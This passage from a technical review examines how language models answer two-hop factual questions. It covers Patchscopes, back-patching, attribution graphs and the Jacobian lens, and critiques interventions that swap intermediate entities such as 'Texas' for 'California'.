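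Patchscopes also failed to find the bridge entity at the subject for between a quarter and just over half of the correctly answered questions. The method may have missed it in some of these cases, and in others the model may have answered without the bridge entity.

### How easy it is to find a name

For a 32-layer model, Biran and colleagues inserted each hidden state into 32 target layers and generated three texts each time. This produced 96 texts per source layer, and a match in any one of them counted as a success.

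Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* that generous counting of this kind can change results a lot. They tested Patchscopes on single-hop facts in Llama 3.1 8B. When a match from any target layer counted, it identified an athlete's sport 73% of the time, averaged over source layers 1 to 15. With layer 15 as the only source and the first layer as the only target, it succeeded 16% of the time. They also trained a model on facts about fictional people, shuffled so that a person's name gave no clue to their attributes. A copy of the model without this training, decoding the trained model's hidden states, still produced the right sport for 24% of these people and the right board game for 27%. Li and colleagues think most of these matches were due to chance, because there are few common sports and board games. When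 the attributes were made up, the success rate fell to zero.

John Lennon is one of thousands of possible performers, so chance matches should be much rarer in *Hopping Too Late* than for sports. They also wouldn't easily produce the same order in six models. More seriously, the decoding run may do the first hop itself. Li and colleagues taught made-up facts to the decoding model only, then gave it hidden states from a model that had never learned them. The decoding model produced the attributes it had been taught 24% to 50% of the time. Chance probably accounts for some of this, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but the other model's hidden states can't have contained the facts.

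Biran and colleagues used the same model for both runs, so the same facts were available in each. A hidden state that represents only the song "Imagine" could therefore lead to John Lennon's name, since a description of the song is likely to mention him. How much this matters depends on whether a match must be the entity described or can come from anywhere in the text.

The results for wrong answers suggest that decoding adds some computation of its own. Patchscopes decoded the correct answer from the last position for 33% to 65% of the questions that the models got wrong. In some of these cases, the model may have computed the correct answer but output another. In others, the decoding run may have finished a computation that the original run had too few layers left to complete, since inserting a state from a late layer into an early one gives it many more layers to pass through.

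### Running out of layers

Biran and colleagues used three tests to show that information travels from "Imagine" to "is". In the first, attention knockout, they blocked attention from "is" to "Imagine" in seven adjacent layers at a time and checked whether the model still answered correctly. In the other two, they looked for the bridge entity at the last position, using Patchscopes and a version of the logit lens that decodes the output of a single attention or MLP sublayer. At least one test detected a transfer in 78% to 97% of correctly answered questions, typically in the middle layers.

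This figure combines tests that support different conclusions. A knockout can show that the last position depends on information from "Imagine", but that information could be the song's identity rather than Lennon's. The other two tests identify the bridge entity but don't show that the model uses it.

The title "Hopping Too Late" refers to the idea that many failures occur because the first hop finishes after the layers that store the second fact. The timing data give this some support. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity first became readable at layer 8.9 for correctly answered questions and 11.9 for the others. But the gap is only 0.2 layers in Llama 2 7B, and the order is slightly reversed in two of the six models. In five models, information also seemed to reach the last position earlier when the model answered wrongly, which might mean that it left the subject too soon. However, for wrong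 answers, Biran and colleagues counted any change in the output as a successful knockout, and this looser criterion could by itself produce earlier detections.

Back-patching is a more direct test. It saves the hidden state from a later layer, runs the same prompt again, and inserts the state at the same position in an earlier layer. For example, if the hidden state at "Imagine" doesn't represent Lennon until layer 20, one could insert that state at layer 8 so that the layers in between process it again. This adds no new facts or weights to the model. If the only problem was that the model identified Lennon too late, it should now be able to answer.

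Back-patching at the subject repaired between 32% (Llama 2 13B) and 66% (Pythia 6.9B) of the wrong answers, and back-patching at the last position repaired between 36% and 62%. In Llama 2 13B, the successes at the last position came mainly from moving states from upper layers to low ones, as one would expect if the second hop needed more layers.

These figures are best cases, because a question counts as repaired if any pair of layers gives the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, and the 80-layer Llama 3 70B has 3,160. Biran and colleagues acknowledge that back-patching isn't a practical way to answer questions, because nobody knows in advance which pair to choose. The selection of questions may also raise the repair rate. The model knows both facts in every case, so the right answer may already rank just below the top, and many kinds of disturbance might move it up. A useful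 control would insert equally large random changes, or count how often some pair of layers produces a particular wrong answer. Without such a control, we can't treat a repair rate of 66% as the share of failures caused by the first hop finishing too late.

### When the bridge entity wins

*Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) explains these failures somewhat differently. Its prompts name the subject first, as in "Mozart's mother's spouse is". With this word order, the model has no access to "mother" at the position of "Mozart", so the first hop has to happen later in the sentence.

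Their method, logit flow, measures how much each neuron in the attention and MLP parts raises the log probability of the final answer. It also estimates how strongly earlier neurons activate the important later ones. From 889 single-hop prompts such as "Mozart's mother is", they identified four stages in Llama 2 7B:

1. At "Mozart", MLP neurons add information about him.
2. At the same position, attention neurons extract his attributes, with Maria (his mother) and Leopold (his father) both among them.
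3. At "mother" and at the last position, MLP neurons combine this information with the relation.
4. At these later positions, attention and MLP neurons extract Maria.

The first two stages mostly use layers 7 to 20, and the last two use layers 20 to 31. A second hop would have to repeat some of this work for Maria, but Maria only becomes available near the top of the network.

To see what goes wrong, Yu and colleagues compared the model's preference for three candidate answers on 568 two-hop questions in which all three entities are people. For the Mozart prompt, the candidates are Leopold (the correct answer), Maria (the bridge entity) and Constanze (Mozart's own wife). The correct answer came first in 52.3% of cases, the bridge entity in 42.4%, and the counterpart of Constanze in 5.3%.

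The model wrongly answers "Maria", the bridge entity, eight times as often as "Constanze", which suggests that it usually completes the first hop and then fails to get past it. If it just added up associations with "Mozart", "mother" and "spouse", one might expect the two errors to be about equally common. The difference may depend on the word order, however, because "Mozart's mother" is a complete phrase in this prompt.

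In the failed cases, the last position takes in a lot of information from "mother" at around layer 28. This leaves only layers 28 to 31 to get from Maria to Leopold. These layers raise Leopold's score, but the same information raises Maria's score more. Yu and colleagues therefore only partly agree with the "hopping too late" hypothesis. The last layers contain some of the knowledge for the second hop, but the model fails because the bridge entity scores higher than the answer.

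Yu and colleagues' remedy, back attention, lets lower layers read higher-layer states from other positions. Information about Maria computed near the top of the network would then be available to the lower layers at the end of the prompt. On arithmetic tasks, a one-layer transformer with back attention, trained from scratch, was as accurate as an ordinary two-layer one. They also added back attention to four existing language models, and accuracy improved on five reasoning datasets. This shows that models can benefit from giving lower layers access to higher-layer results. It's weaker evidence about why the original models failed, because the new component also gives them extra capacity.

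*Racing Thoughts* (2024) gives a similar explanation for a broader class of errors, in which a model misreads its context. Its "race conditions" hypothesis is that later tokens sometimes read the subject before the model has finished processing it. The paper proposes recurrent connections from the later layers of earlier tokens to the early layers of later tokens, an idea much like back attention. Looped models, which run the same layers several times, are another way around the limit.

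### Do more hops use more layers?

If each hop needs its own stretch of layers, a four-hop question should use deeper layers than a two-hop question. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) tested this in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* by skipping individual layers and measuring how much later computations changed. They then calculated a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's importance. On MQuAKE, a set of questions with two to four hops, the score didn't rise with the number of hops.

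This is not a very serious problem for a strict pipeline. The comparison uses only 20 random questions for each number of hops, and if the model fails many of the longer ones, there may be no long computation to find. The score also counts only effects on later tokens, so it largely misses computation that contributes directly to the next word at the last position, where Biran and colleagues place the second hop.

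Csordás and colleagues also conclude that the second half of the network mostly refines predictions instead of building on intermediate results. This is compatible with a two-hop pipeline that finishes in the first half. In Llama 3 8B, Patchscopes detected the bridge entity at layer 8.9 and the answer at layer 13.5 on average, both within that half. It's harder to see how four successive hops would fit into the same layers.

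### Answers that appear too early

Liu and colleagues also used MQuAKE, with GPT-J (an open model with 6 billion parameters, released in 2021) and Llama 3 8B. They kept the questions for which a model correctly answered both the full question and each hop separately, then applied Patchscopes as Biran and colleagues did. They use the term "layer-order inversion" for cases where the final answer becomes readable at the last position in an earlier layer than the first bridge entity does at the subject. The table gives the average layer at which each first became readable.

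| Model | Hops | Correct cases | First bridge entity at the subject | Answer at the last position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 2 | 233 | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| GPT-J | 3 | 133 | 3.60 | 5.05 |
| GPT-J | 4 | 42 | 5.37 | 9.47 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 609 | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 330 | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 275 | 5.61 | 4.24 |

Neither model shows an inversion on two-hop questions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that earlier work found an orderly pipeline because it didn't test questions with more than two hops. But only one of the six rows, for four-hop questions in Llama 3, shows an inversion. GPT-J keeps the expected order throughout, although its four-hop average comes from at most 42 questions.

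Individual questions vary a lot around these averages. Among the Llama 3 questions where both entities were readable, the answer came first in 37% of two-hop cases, 46% of three-hop cases and 70% of four-hop cases. The last figure comes from 116 questions and has a 95% confidence interval of 61% to 77%, so the trend is unlikely to be due to a few extreme questions. Within the last position, the order for four-hop questions in Llama 3 is the exact reverse of what a pipeline would produce. The answer appears at layer 4.2, followed by the third bridge entity at 6.1, the second at 13.2 and the first at 19.4.

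To explain this, Liu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of recall within their recall-and-extract framework. In vertical recall, the familiar kind, successive layers add facts at one position, such as the subject. In horizontal recall, the words so far make related facts more likely at later positions. For the Dallas question, the words "capital", "state" and "Dallas" could start to make "Austin" more likely at the last position, before the model has identified the state as Texas.

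They write the probability of the answer as a sum over paths. In simplified form:

P(answer) ≈ P(hop-by-hop path) × P(hop 1) × P(hop 2) × … + P(direct path) × P(answer given the direct path) + other paths

This gives a natural reason for inversion to increase with the number of hops. Suppose each hop succeeds with probability 0.8. A two-hop chain then succeeds with probability 0.64 and a four-hop chain with 0.41, while the direct path doesn't have to get weaker. The formula also includes a pipeline as one of the paths, and Liu and colleagues think it is often the dominant one on two-hop questions. In that respect, their account is a version of parallel routes.

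The account also fits most of the earlier findings. On this view, back-patching works because it strengthens weak recall in the early layers. Liu and colleagues likewise attribute failures to insufficient recall of later-hop facts and insufficient extraction, and they find that these facts are less often readable when a model gets the full question wrong. But an account that allows for a pipeline, a direct path and everything in between is hard to refute with a single result. To compete with the pipeline account, it needs to predict which path a model will use for a given question.

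### Testing the early signal

To test whether early recall affects the answer, Liu and colleagues added random noise to the subject's embedding and recorded the resulting hidden states. They then inserted these states one at a time into a normal run and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. In GPT-J, replacing shallow-layer states at the last few tokens lowered the probability more than replacing them at the subject, and the effect grew with the number of hops. They call this early recall an "intuition-like" signal. In Llama 3, the last tokens mattered much less than the subject.

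The noise affects only the subject, so the replaced states at the last tokens differ from the originals only in what attention has already carried over from the subject. The GPT-J result therefore can't be due only to the wording after the subject. The model needs information about the subject that reaches the end of the question early. That information might be an early version of the answer, as Liu and colleagues suggest, but it could equally be the subject's identity, which later layers use to work through the hops.

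The two main pieces of evidence also come from different models. Llama 3 has the inverted average but only a weak effect of early states at the last tokens, while GPT-J has a strong effect but no inverted average. Finding both in one model would be more convincing.

### Guesses, noise and first appearances

A question's wording can narrow down its answer considerably. If a long question asks for a continent or the capital of a country, a model can produce a list of plausible candidates before it has worked through any of the hops. With around a hundred generated texts per layer, Patchscopes may well turn up the right one. This would count as recall of the answer, even though the model had not yet determined which candidate was correct.

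Selecting correctly answered questions could make this worse. GPT-J got 42 four-hop questions right and 638 wrong, and a weak model's few successes are likely to include many questions with easily guessed answers. Llama 3 got 275 right and 565 wrong, so the problem should be smaller, but still greater than for two-hop questions. Liu and colleagues also require correct answers to the individual hops, but this doesn't remove guessable questions. Biran and colleagues at least dropped questions that a model could answer without the subject or the first relation.

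Noise is a particular problem because the measure is the *earliest* layer at which a name appears, so a single false match in a shallow layer determines the result. Suppose that one in 2,000 generated texts contains the right answer by chance. With 96 texts per layer, about a fifth of questions would have a false match in the first five layers. The chance rate could be much higher for a common country or city.

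Liu and colleagues recognise this and repeat the analysis with two filters. Each discards the 90% of generated texts least similar to the question, the first across the whole dataset and the second question by question. The inversion on four-hop questions in Llama 3 remains but shrinks from 1.37 layers to 0.17 with the first filter and 0.78 with the second. Filtering also shows that some of the raw results are unreliable. On three-hop questions, the unfiltered data put the final answer at the *subject* position at around layer 2.6 in both models, before any bridge entity. After question-by-question filtering, it appears at layer 5.1 in GPT-J and 6.8 in Llama 3.

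Filtering by similarity to the question should remove random text, but it is likely to miss guesses based on the question's wording, because those resemble the question too. A better control would keep the wording and change the subject. If "Austin" is equally readable in layer 4 whether the question is about Dallas or Oakland, the early reading reflects a guess about state capitals. If it is much more readable for Dallas, the model has already connected the subject with the answer.

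The logit lens tends to detect entities late, and Patchscopes can detect them too early. In Llama 2 7B, Yang and colleagues found the clearest recall of the bridge entity at layers 20 and 31, while Biran and colleagues first decoded it at layer 8.9 on average. Although these are different measurements, the gap is too large to treat either number as the layer where the first hop finishes. Even a reliable early reading would not show when the model computes its final answer.

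An early "Austin" is also compatible with a pipeline. It could reflect the weak form of parallel hops, in which a model promotes several state capitals in layer 4 and selects one only after it has identified Texas in layer 9.

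## Changing the intermediate answer inside the model

Reading the model layer by layer can show that it represents Texas, but not that later layers use Texas to find the capital. Replacing Texas with California inside the model tests this directly, because the answer should change to "Sacramento" only if later layers use the state represented there. It is hard to change the bridge entity without changing anything else, and the studies differ mainly in how well they do this.

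### Deleting the bridge entity

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs*, tried deletion. (This is a different team from the one that tested Patchscopes on athletes.) They used two small open models, Llama 2 7B and OpenAlpaca 3B, and two-hop questions from MQuAKE. With the logit lens at the last position, they found that the bridge entity peaks in an earlier layer than the answer, on average. They then edited one layer at a time so that the bridge entity's tokens would have the lowest score in the whole vocabulary while all other tokens kept theirs:

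h* = h + (v* − v) W⁺

Here v is the list of logit-lens scores for the hidden state h, v* is the target list, and W⁺, the pseudoinverse of the output matrix, converts a change in scores into a change in the hidden state. After each edit, they let the model finish running and measured how far the probability of the final answer fell.

Editing layers 15 to 20 lowered it in both models. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen tokens had almost no effect in any layer.

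However, random tokens are a weak control. A hidden state in Llama 2 7B has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so in general no edit can change one token's score and leave all the others unchanged. The pseudoinverse gives the closest approximation. Deleting "France" may therefore also lower the score of a related word such as "Paris", while a random token is unlikely to have this kind of link to the answer. Deleting a different country would have been a better comparison. But this side effect should matter at least as much in the last layers, where little computation remains to correct it. The deletions have their effect mainly in the middle layers, which is some evidence for a real second hop.

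### Repairing wrong answers

Li and colleagues also studied questions that the models got wrong even though they answered each hop correctly on its own. In a sample of 200 two-hop examples, Llama 2 7B's most common error, at 36%, was to stop at the bridge entity. Asked for the head of state of the country where the artist ORLAN holds citizenship, the model answered "France". This fits Yu and colleagues' finding that the bridge entity often outscores the answer. Another 12% looked like shortcuts. Asked for the home country of the sport associated with Giorgio Chinaglia, an Italian footballer, the model answered "Italy" instead of "England".

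To find where these failures arise, the researchers ran each failed question and then ran its second hop separately, using a prompt such as "The head of state of France is". They copied the output of one attention or MLP component from the second-hop run into the failed run and checked whether the right answer became more likely. Copying the attention output at the last position in layers 18 and 19 helped most. These layers are in the range where deletion had an effect.

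It is unclear what the copy contained. The second-hop prompt names France, so by layer 18 attention could already be moving "Macron" to the last position, much as Geva and colleagues describe for single facts. The copy would then supply the answer, and the model would not need to perform the second hop.

The next experiment helps to separate these possibilities. The researchers made the repair permanent with CREME, a method that changes the output weights of the attention part they had located. The edited weights turn the input from the failed question into the output from the second-hop prompt, while the response to other inputs changes as little as possible. Each edit uses a single question.

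One such question was which country the creator of C. Auguste Dupin belongs to. Dupin is a fictional French detective, and the model answered "France", although his creator, Edgar Allan Poe, was American. After the edit, the model answered paraphrases of the question correctly. When asked in which city Dupin's creator died, a question the edit had not used, it also changed its answer from "Paris" to "Baltimore". This suggests that the edit supplied Poe, since supplying only "United States" would not easily lead to Baltimore.

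The overall results are less dramatic. In Llama 2 7B, the share of edited questions for which the right answer scored higher than the model's earlier wrong one rose from 59.5% to 87.5%, and for paraphrases it rose from 35.7% to 52.9%. On questions that share only the first hop, like the one about Baltimore, the probability of the right answer rose by an average of 127% in Llama 2 7B and 361% in OpenAlpaca. These averages are of relative increases, so a rise from 0.01% to 0.1% counts as 900%, and a few such cases can account for most of the average.

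The same study compared CREME with memory injection, which adds the bridge entity directly to the residual stream. In Llama 2 7B, memory injection raised the probability of the target answer on unrelated questions by 2,672% on average, from a base of 0.3%, while CREME raised it by 86%. Interventions can therefore mislead, because adding a bridge entity can make associated words more likely even when the question doesn't ask for them.

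### The Dallas prompt

Lindsey and colleagues first mapped the paths by which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku reaches an answer, and then intervened in the model. Their main two-hop prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is".

A single neuron in a language model usually takes part in many unrelated computations, so the researchers could not simply switch off a "Texas neuron". They therefore trained a second network, the replacement model, which uses 30 million features to reproduce what Haiku's MLP layers do. A feature is an artificial neuron that stays off for most text and often responds to one recognisable kind of content, such as mentions of Texas. For a given prompt, they added correction terms for whatever the features failed to reproduce and fixed the attention patterns (which positions read from which) at Haiku's values. With these additions, the replacement model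 exactly reproduces Haiku's output on that prompt.

The researchers could then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how the active features affect each other and the output. An arrow from one feature to another means the first directly raises or lowers the second. The full graphs are very large, so the researchers removed weak connections and grouped similar features by hand. The "Texas" group, for example, combines several features that respond to different Texas-related contexts.

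The simplified graph for the Dallas prompt has these paths:

- "Dallas", with some help from "state", activates the Texas features.
- "Capital" activates features that make the model name a capital, whichever one it is. The researchers call this group "say a capital".
- The Texas and "say a capital" features together raise the score of "Austin", partly by activating a further group called "say Austin".
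- "Dallas" also activates "say Austin" directly, without Texas.

This is the clearest case of parallel routes. Lindsey and colleagues call the direct path from "Dallas" to "say Austin" the shortcut. The graph also contains the weak form of parallel hops, since the path from "capital" to "say a capital" doesn't depend on Texas. It provides no evidence about parallel candidates, because Texas is the only state in the simplified graph.

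The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers checked the graph against Haiku itself. They inhibited one group of features at a time by setting the group's activations to −2 times their normal values.

| Inhibited group | Effect on the next word |
|---|---|
| None | Austin 98% |
| "State" | Austin 91% |
| "Dallas" | Albany 34%, Sacramento 33% |
| "Capital" | Texas 66% |
| "Say a capital" | Texas 76% |
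| "Texas" | Austin falls to 6%, with no clear replacement |

These results fit two separate contributions, one that determines the state and one that makes the answer a capital. Without "Dallas", the model still names a state capital but can no longer select the right one. Without "capital" or "say a capital", it answers with the bridge entity, the same error Llama 2 made with France.

To replace Texas with another region, the researchers then ran similar prompts about other cities, such as Oakland, and identified the features for each city's region. In the Dallas prompt, they inhibited the Texas features and inserted the other region's features, amplified by the factor in the table.

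| Inserted region | City in the source prompt | Strength | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Oakland | 2× | Sacramento 97% |
| Georgia | Savannah | 2× | Atlanta 78% |
| British Columbia | Vancouver | 8× | Victoria 92% |
| China | Shanghai | 8× | Beijing 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | Thessaloniki | 8× | Constantinople 93% |

A stored link between Dallas and Austin can't explain any of these answers. The second step seems to use whatever region it receives, even one that makes the prompt nonsensical. The region features probably didn't already contain the capital's name, either. When the researchers inhibited "capital" and left Texas in place, the model output "Texas", not "Austin", so at least in the original prompt, the state's features weren't enough to produce the city without the relation.

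The only evidence for the shortcut is an arrow in the graph, which is much weaker than the evidence for the pipeline. Inhibiting "Dallas" disables both routes, so that experiment can't separate them, and the researchers don't report cutting only the arrow from "Dallas" to "say Austin". In the California swap, the shortcut should still have pushed the output toward Austin, but Austin isn't among the leading outputs. Either the shortcut contributes little on this prompt, or the swap was strong enough to outweigh it.

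Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes. Even those graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. The correction terms have no interpretation, and because the attention patterns are fixed, a graph can't show why the last position reads from "Dallas".

Some of the internal checks are also less independent than they look. During an intervention, the researchers hold the layers up to a chosen layer at their altered values, and direct effects on other features within that range automatically match the graph. Longer chains in the graph may not exist in Haiku. For these reasons, the researchers give most weight to changes in the model's output. They also labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects, which makes it harder to fit the groups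 to the results.

### The Jacobian lens

Graphs of this kind take a lot of work for each prompt. The Jacobian lens, described earlier as a correction to the logit lens, is an easier way to find and swap a bridge entity. Anthropic researchers published it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It is meant to find, for each word in the vocabulary, the direction in a layer that tends to make the model say that word, now or later in the text.

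A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, in this case those of the final vector with respect to an earlier layer's vector. For layer ℓ, the researchers compute

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

over one thousand prompts, all positions t, and all positions t′ at or after t. They then read a hidden state with

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

If J_ℓ were the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this would be the ordinary logit lens. Each row of W J_ℓ is the lens vector for one word.

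Averaging the Jacobian over many texts matters for two-hop questions. In a prompt about web-spinning animals, the direction for "spider" might also push the model towards "8". A Jacobian computed from that prompt alone would mix this effect with the general tendency to say "spider". Averaging over a thousand unrelated texts should mostly remove the link to "8".

To swap two words, s and t, the researchers put their lens vectors side by side in a matrix V and calculate how much of each the hidden state contains:

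c = V⁺h

They exchange the two numbers in c and put the result back:

h_new = h + V(c_swapped − c)

If a hidden state contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 unit of "ant", the swap changes it to 1 unit of "spider" and 5 of "ant". The basic version uses only strengths that the model produced, so it is gentler than setting Texas to −2 times its normal value. But the researchers apply it at every token position across a range of layers, so the model has little chance to restore the original word.

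### From eight legs to six

Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally completes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". Replacing its internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant" changed the top answer to "6". When asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the model represented "big" in English in its middle layers and answered with the Chinese word for "big". Replacing the representations of the English words "big" and "bigger" with those of "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long".

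The researchers swapped the bridge entity for a random alternative of the same kind on 50 two-hop factual prompts. The answer matching the replacement then ranked first in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

They also tested whether the lens vector for "spider" contains some "8", which would mean the swap inserts the new answer directly. If it did, swapping "spider" for "ant" should take effect at about the same depth as swapping "8" for "6". In the successful trials for Sonnet 4.5, swapping the bridge entity took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer did. This is good evidence that the model uses the bridge entity before it has worked out the answer, and it deals with the association problem better than Li and colleagues' random tokens do.

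The researchers also compared the effect of swapping the part of the bridge entity's representation that the lens captures with the effect of swapping the rest. For each of 90 two-hop prompts, they averaged the model's hidden states over other prompts that imply the same bridge entity and subtracted the average over all bridge entities. They then split the resulting vector into a part made of a few lens vectors and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder.

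Much of that 28% came from later layers rebuilding the bridge entity. When the researchers held the lens part at its original value throughout the run, the success rate for the remainder fell to 6%. So when a question involves France without naming it, most of the model's representation of France may play little role in how it answers. A decoder trained on hidden states could easily pick up this larger, mostly unused part.

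The order also held for one longer calculation. Given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5 answered 49. In the lens readings, the intermediate results 21 and 42 and the answer 49 at first rose together, then separated at around 71% of the network's depth. 21 reached the top rank first, then 42, then 49 in the final layers. In activation patching, the same depths mattered for the answer. The joint rise might mean that the steps overlap at first, or just that arithmetic prompts make many plausible numbers more likely.

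Finally, the researchers deleted the ten strongest lens vectors at each position in a range of layers, sparing those for words the model was already likely to output. In the heaviest version of this intervention, accuracy on the two-hop prompts fell from near-perfect to almost zero. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark hardly changed. On school mathematics problems, accuracy fell much less when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly, as one would expect if writing down an intermediate answer, such as "Texas", removes the need to hold it internally.

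This ablation is less specific than the swaps. It also seriously reduced performance on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and on translation and summarization, which don't require the model to join two facts in the same way. Some of the two-hop failures may therefore come from a poorer grasp of the question rather than the loss of the bridge entity.

### One country, several questions

If a bridge entity is the input to a second hop, the same replacement should work for any second hop. The researchers tested this with prompts about France's capital, main language and continent, among others. They made the same swap of "France" for "China" each time, and the model gave China's capital, language and continent. Anthropic's summary of the work describes "France" as something the model can use to recall a capital, a currency or a continent.

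This is close to the control for word similarity that the Italy and Rome experiment would need. If the "China" vector only made the model more likely to output "Beijing", it couldn't also produce the right continent.

The larger test had 16 question types about countries, months, animals and number words, with 12 swaps for each. The basic swap put the matching answer first in 76 of 192 trials, or 40%. Doubling its strength raised this to 101, or 53%. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words, and they mostly failed where the original word's lens vector was already weak. The lens has vectors only for single tokens, so it may miss the form in which the model represents small numbers.

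These prompts name France, so they test only the second hop. In a related experiment, the model had to infer the country or language first. The researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish without naming the language, then replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the model while it read the question. When asked for the currency used before the euro, the model answered "Franc" instead of "Peseta". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. Across eight passages, its answers to questions of this kind matched the swapped-in language almost every time.

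Yet when the researchers asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish despite the swap. It also still detected a French sentence inserted into the text. The model evidently represents the language in more than one form, and different tasks use different forms. A failed swap therefore doesn't show that the model fails to represent or use the bridge entity, because the second hop may use a copy that the swap didn't change.

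### Room for more than one candidate

Swapping the intermediate answer does not show whether a model also passes on weaker candidates. Other evidence on this question in the two Anthropic studies is mixed.

The best evidence that a model can hold several candidates at once comes from poetry. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line ending in "grab it" and asked for a rhyming second line. Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. That line normally ended in "rabbit" 81% of the time and "habit" 19%. Suppressing the "rabbit" features raised "habit" to 95%. In another test, the same suppression also changed the words before the rhyme, from "like a starving rabbit" to "a powerful habit". This suggests that each candidate could shape what came next. However, each candidate is also the final word, so this isn't quite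 a distribution feeding a second hop. "Habit" might also have become more likely simply because its competitor was suppressed.

The Jacobian lens researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 another task that resembles the banana question. The model had to work out the length of the lines in a passage and give the first letter of that number. For a passage with lines of about 46 characters, it answered "F". The researchers then replaced every number from 40 to 49 in the lens readings with the corresponding number from 60 to 69, and the answer changed to "S". In a similar counting task, the lens showed 40 together with 39, 41, 43, 50 and 30, which looks like a distribution over nearby candidates. But the swap in the first-letter task replaced ten numbers at once, all starting with the same letter, so the answer would have changed whether the model was using one number or several.

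An experiment with ambiguous input provides evidence against the idea that models hold several candidates at once. The researchers completed sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" with a blend of two country names, mixed in varying proportions. In the early layers, the hidden state reflected the mixture roughly in proportion. From a little over a third of the way through the network, it was close to one country or the other, even when the blend was as ambiguous as possible. If models treated uncertain birthplaces the same way, they would have settled on one country well before the depth at which Shalev and colleagues fitted their regressions. But a model could settle on which word it has read and still represent several possible birthplaces for a singer.

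Counting candidates in a reading is also problematic. The typical hidden state in the middle layers contains about 25 active lens vectors. To see how many separate items this allows, the researchers gave the model long lists of words. When the words were unrelated, only about six were present at any time across all the middle layers, and only one or two in any single layer. When the list consisted of animals, the readings soon filled up with animals, including many that hadn't yet appeared in the list.

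In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues suggest that the figure of 25 may be too high, because several words can express different aspects of one idea. The lists of countries in the 2024 regressions may have the same problem. France, Italy and Spain may all score highly because the model represents three separate candidates, or because it represents the single idea "a country in southern Europe" through the names of countries there.

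### How much of the answer goes through Texas

The swaps establish that a two-stage pipeline can produce the answer in some production models, but not how much the answer normally depends on that pipeline. A 70% success rate doesn't mean that 70% of the computation goes through the bridge entity.

Suppose that Texas adds 4 points to Austin's logit, the direct route from Dallas adds 3, and every other capital has 0. If the effects are linear, swapping Texas for California at normal strength gives Sacramento 4 points and leaves Austin with 3. The trial counts as a success, although the direct route had supplied three-sevenths of Austin's support. If Texas adds 3 points and the direct route adds 4, the same swap fails, even though the pipeline had supplied three-sevenths of the support. The last column shows the effect of setting Texas to −2 times its normal strength and California to 2 times.

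| Support for Austin | Normal swap | Strong swap |
|---|---|---|
| Texas 4, direct route 3 | Sacramento 4, Austin 3 | Sacramento 8, Austin −5 |
| Texas 3, direct route 4 | Sacramento 3, Austin 4 | Sacramento 6, Austin −2 |

In the second row, the direct route is the larger one, but the strong swap still makes Sacramento almost certain. A strong edit can show that a route exists, but it can also make a minor route look like the only one, so we can infer little about the shortcut from the 97% for Sacramento in the Dallas experiment.

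Strong edits can also push a model into states that it never reaches by itself. A negative amount of Texas goes beyond removing Texas and pushes the model away from everything that Texas normally promotes. That may be why inhibiting Texas led to no clear answer, even though "say a capital" was still active and could have produced Albany or Sacramento. Setting the Byzantine Empire to eight times its usual strength takes the model even further from ordinary operation.

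Deleting the bridge entity can also make it look less important than it is. Later layers could undo the deletion by recovering Texas from "Dallas", just as they rebuilt a swapped bridge entity from the remainder. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components that have a similar effect.

It is also unclear how far these results extend beyond Anthropic's models, whose internals outsiders can't examine. In the external commentary, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reproduced some of the Jacobian lens findings on a model with public weights.

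Changing the subject while keeping the bridge entity fixed would better measure each route's share. Researchers could run the Oakland prompt while holding the Texas and California representations at their levels in the Dallas prompt. If only the pipeline matters, Austin should get the same logit as in the Dallas prompt, and any shortfall would be the direct route's contribution. Researchers can already hold lens vectors at chosen values, but neither Anthropic study reports this comparison. The comparison would probably overstate the direct route somewhat, because any part of the Texas representation that researchers failed to hold in place would add to the shortfall.

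## Answers reached without the intermediate step

In the Dallas experiments, Claude 3.5 Haiku reaches Austin mainly through Texas. There is also a direct edge from Dallas to Austin, which may or may not matter. On other questions, a model could reach the answer entirely without the bridge entity, using either a stored link or a sum of loose associations.

### Ten examples and no instructions

Khandelwal and Pavlick compared 18 tasks of the form g(f(x)). Many join two facts, such as going from a landmark to its country and then to that country's capital, or from a product to its maker and then to the maker's chief executive. Others involve words (finding the antonym, then translating it), numbers (adding 100, then doubling) or colors (rotating the hue by 120 degrees, then naming the result).

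The main prompts never state the task. They give ten examples, each with an input and a final answer, and then a new input. For example, after ten films paired with their directors' birth years, "Cape Fear" should lead to "1942", the year Martin Scorsese was born. Khandelwal and Pavlick left out words such as "director" and "born" to avoid pushing the model towards working hop by hop instead of answering directly. The results may therefore not apply to prompts like the Dallas one, which names both relations.

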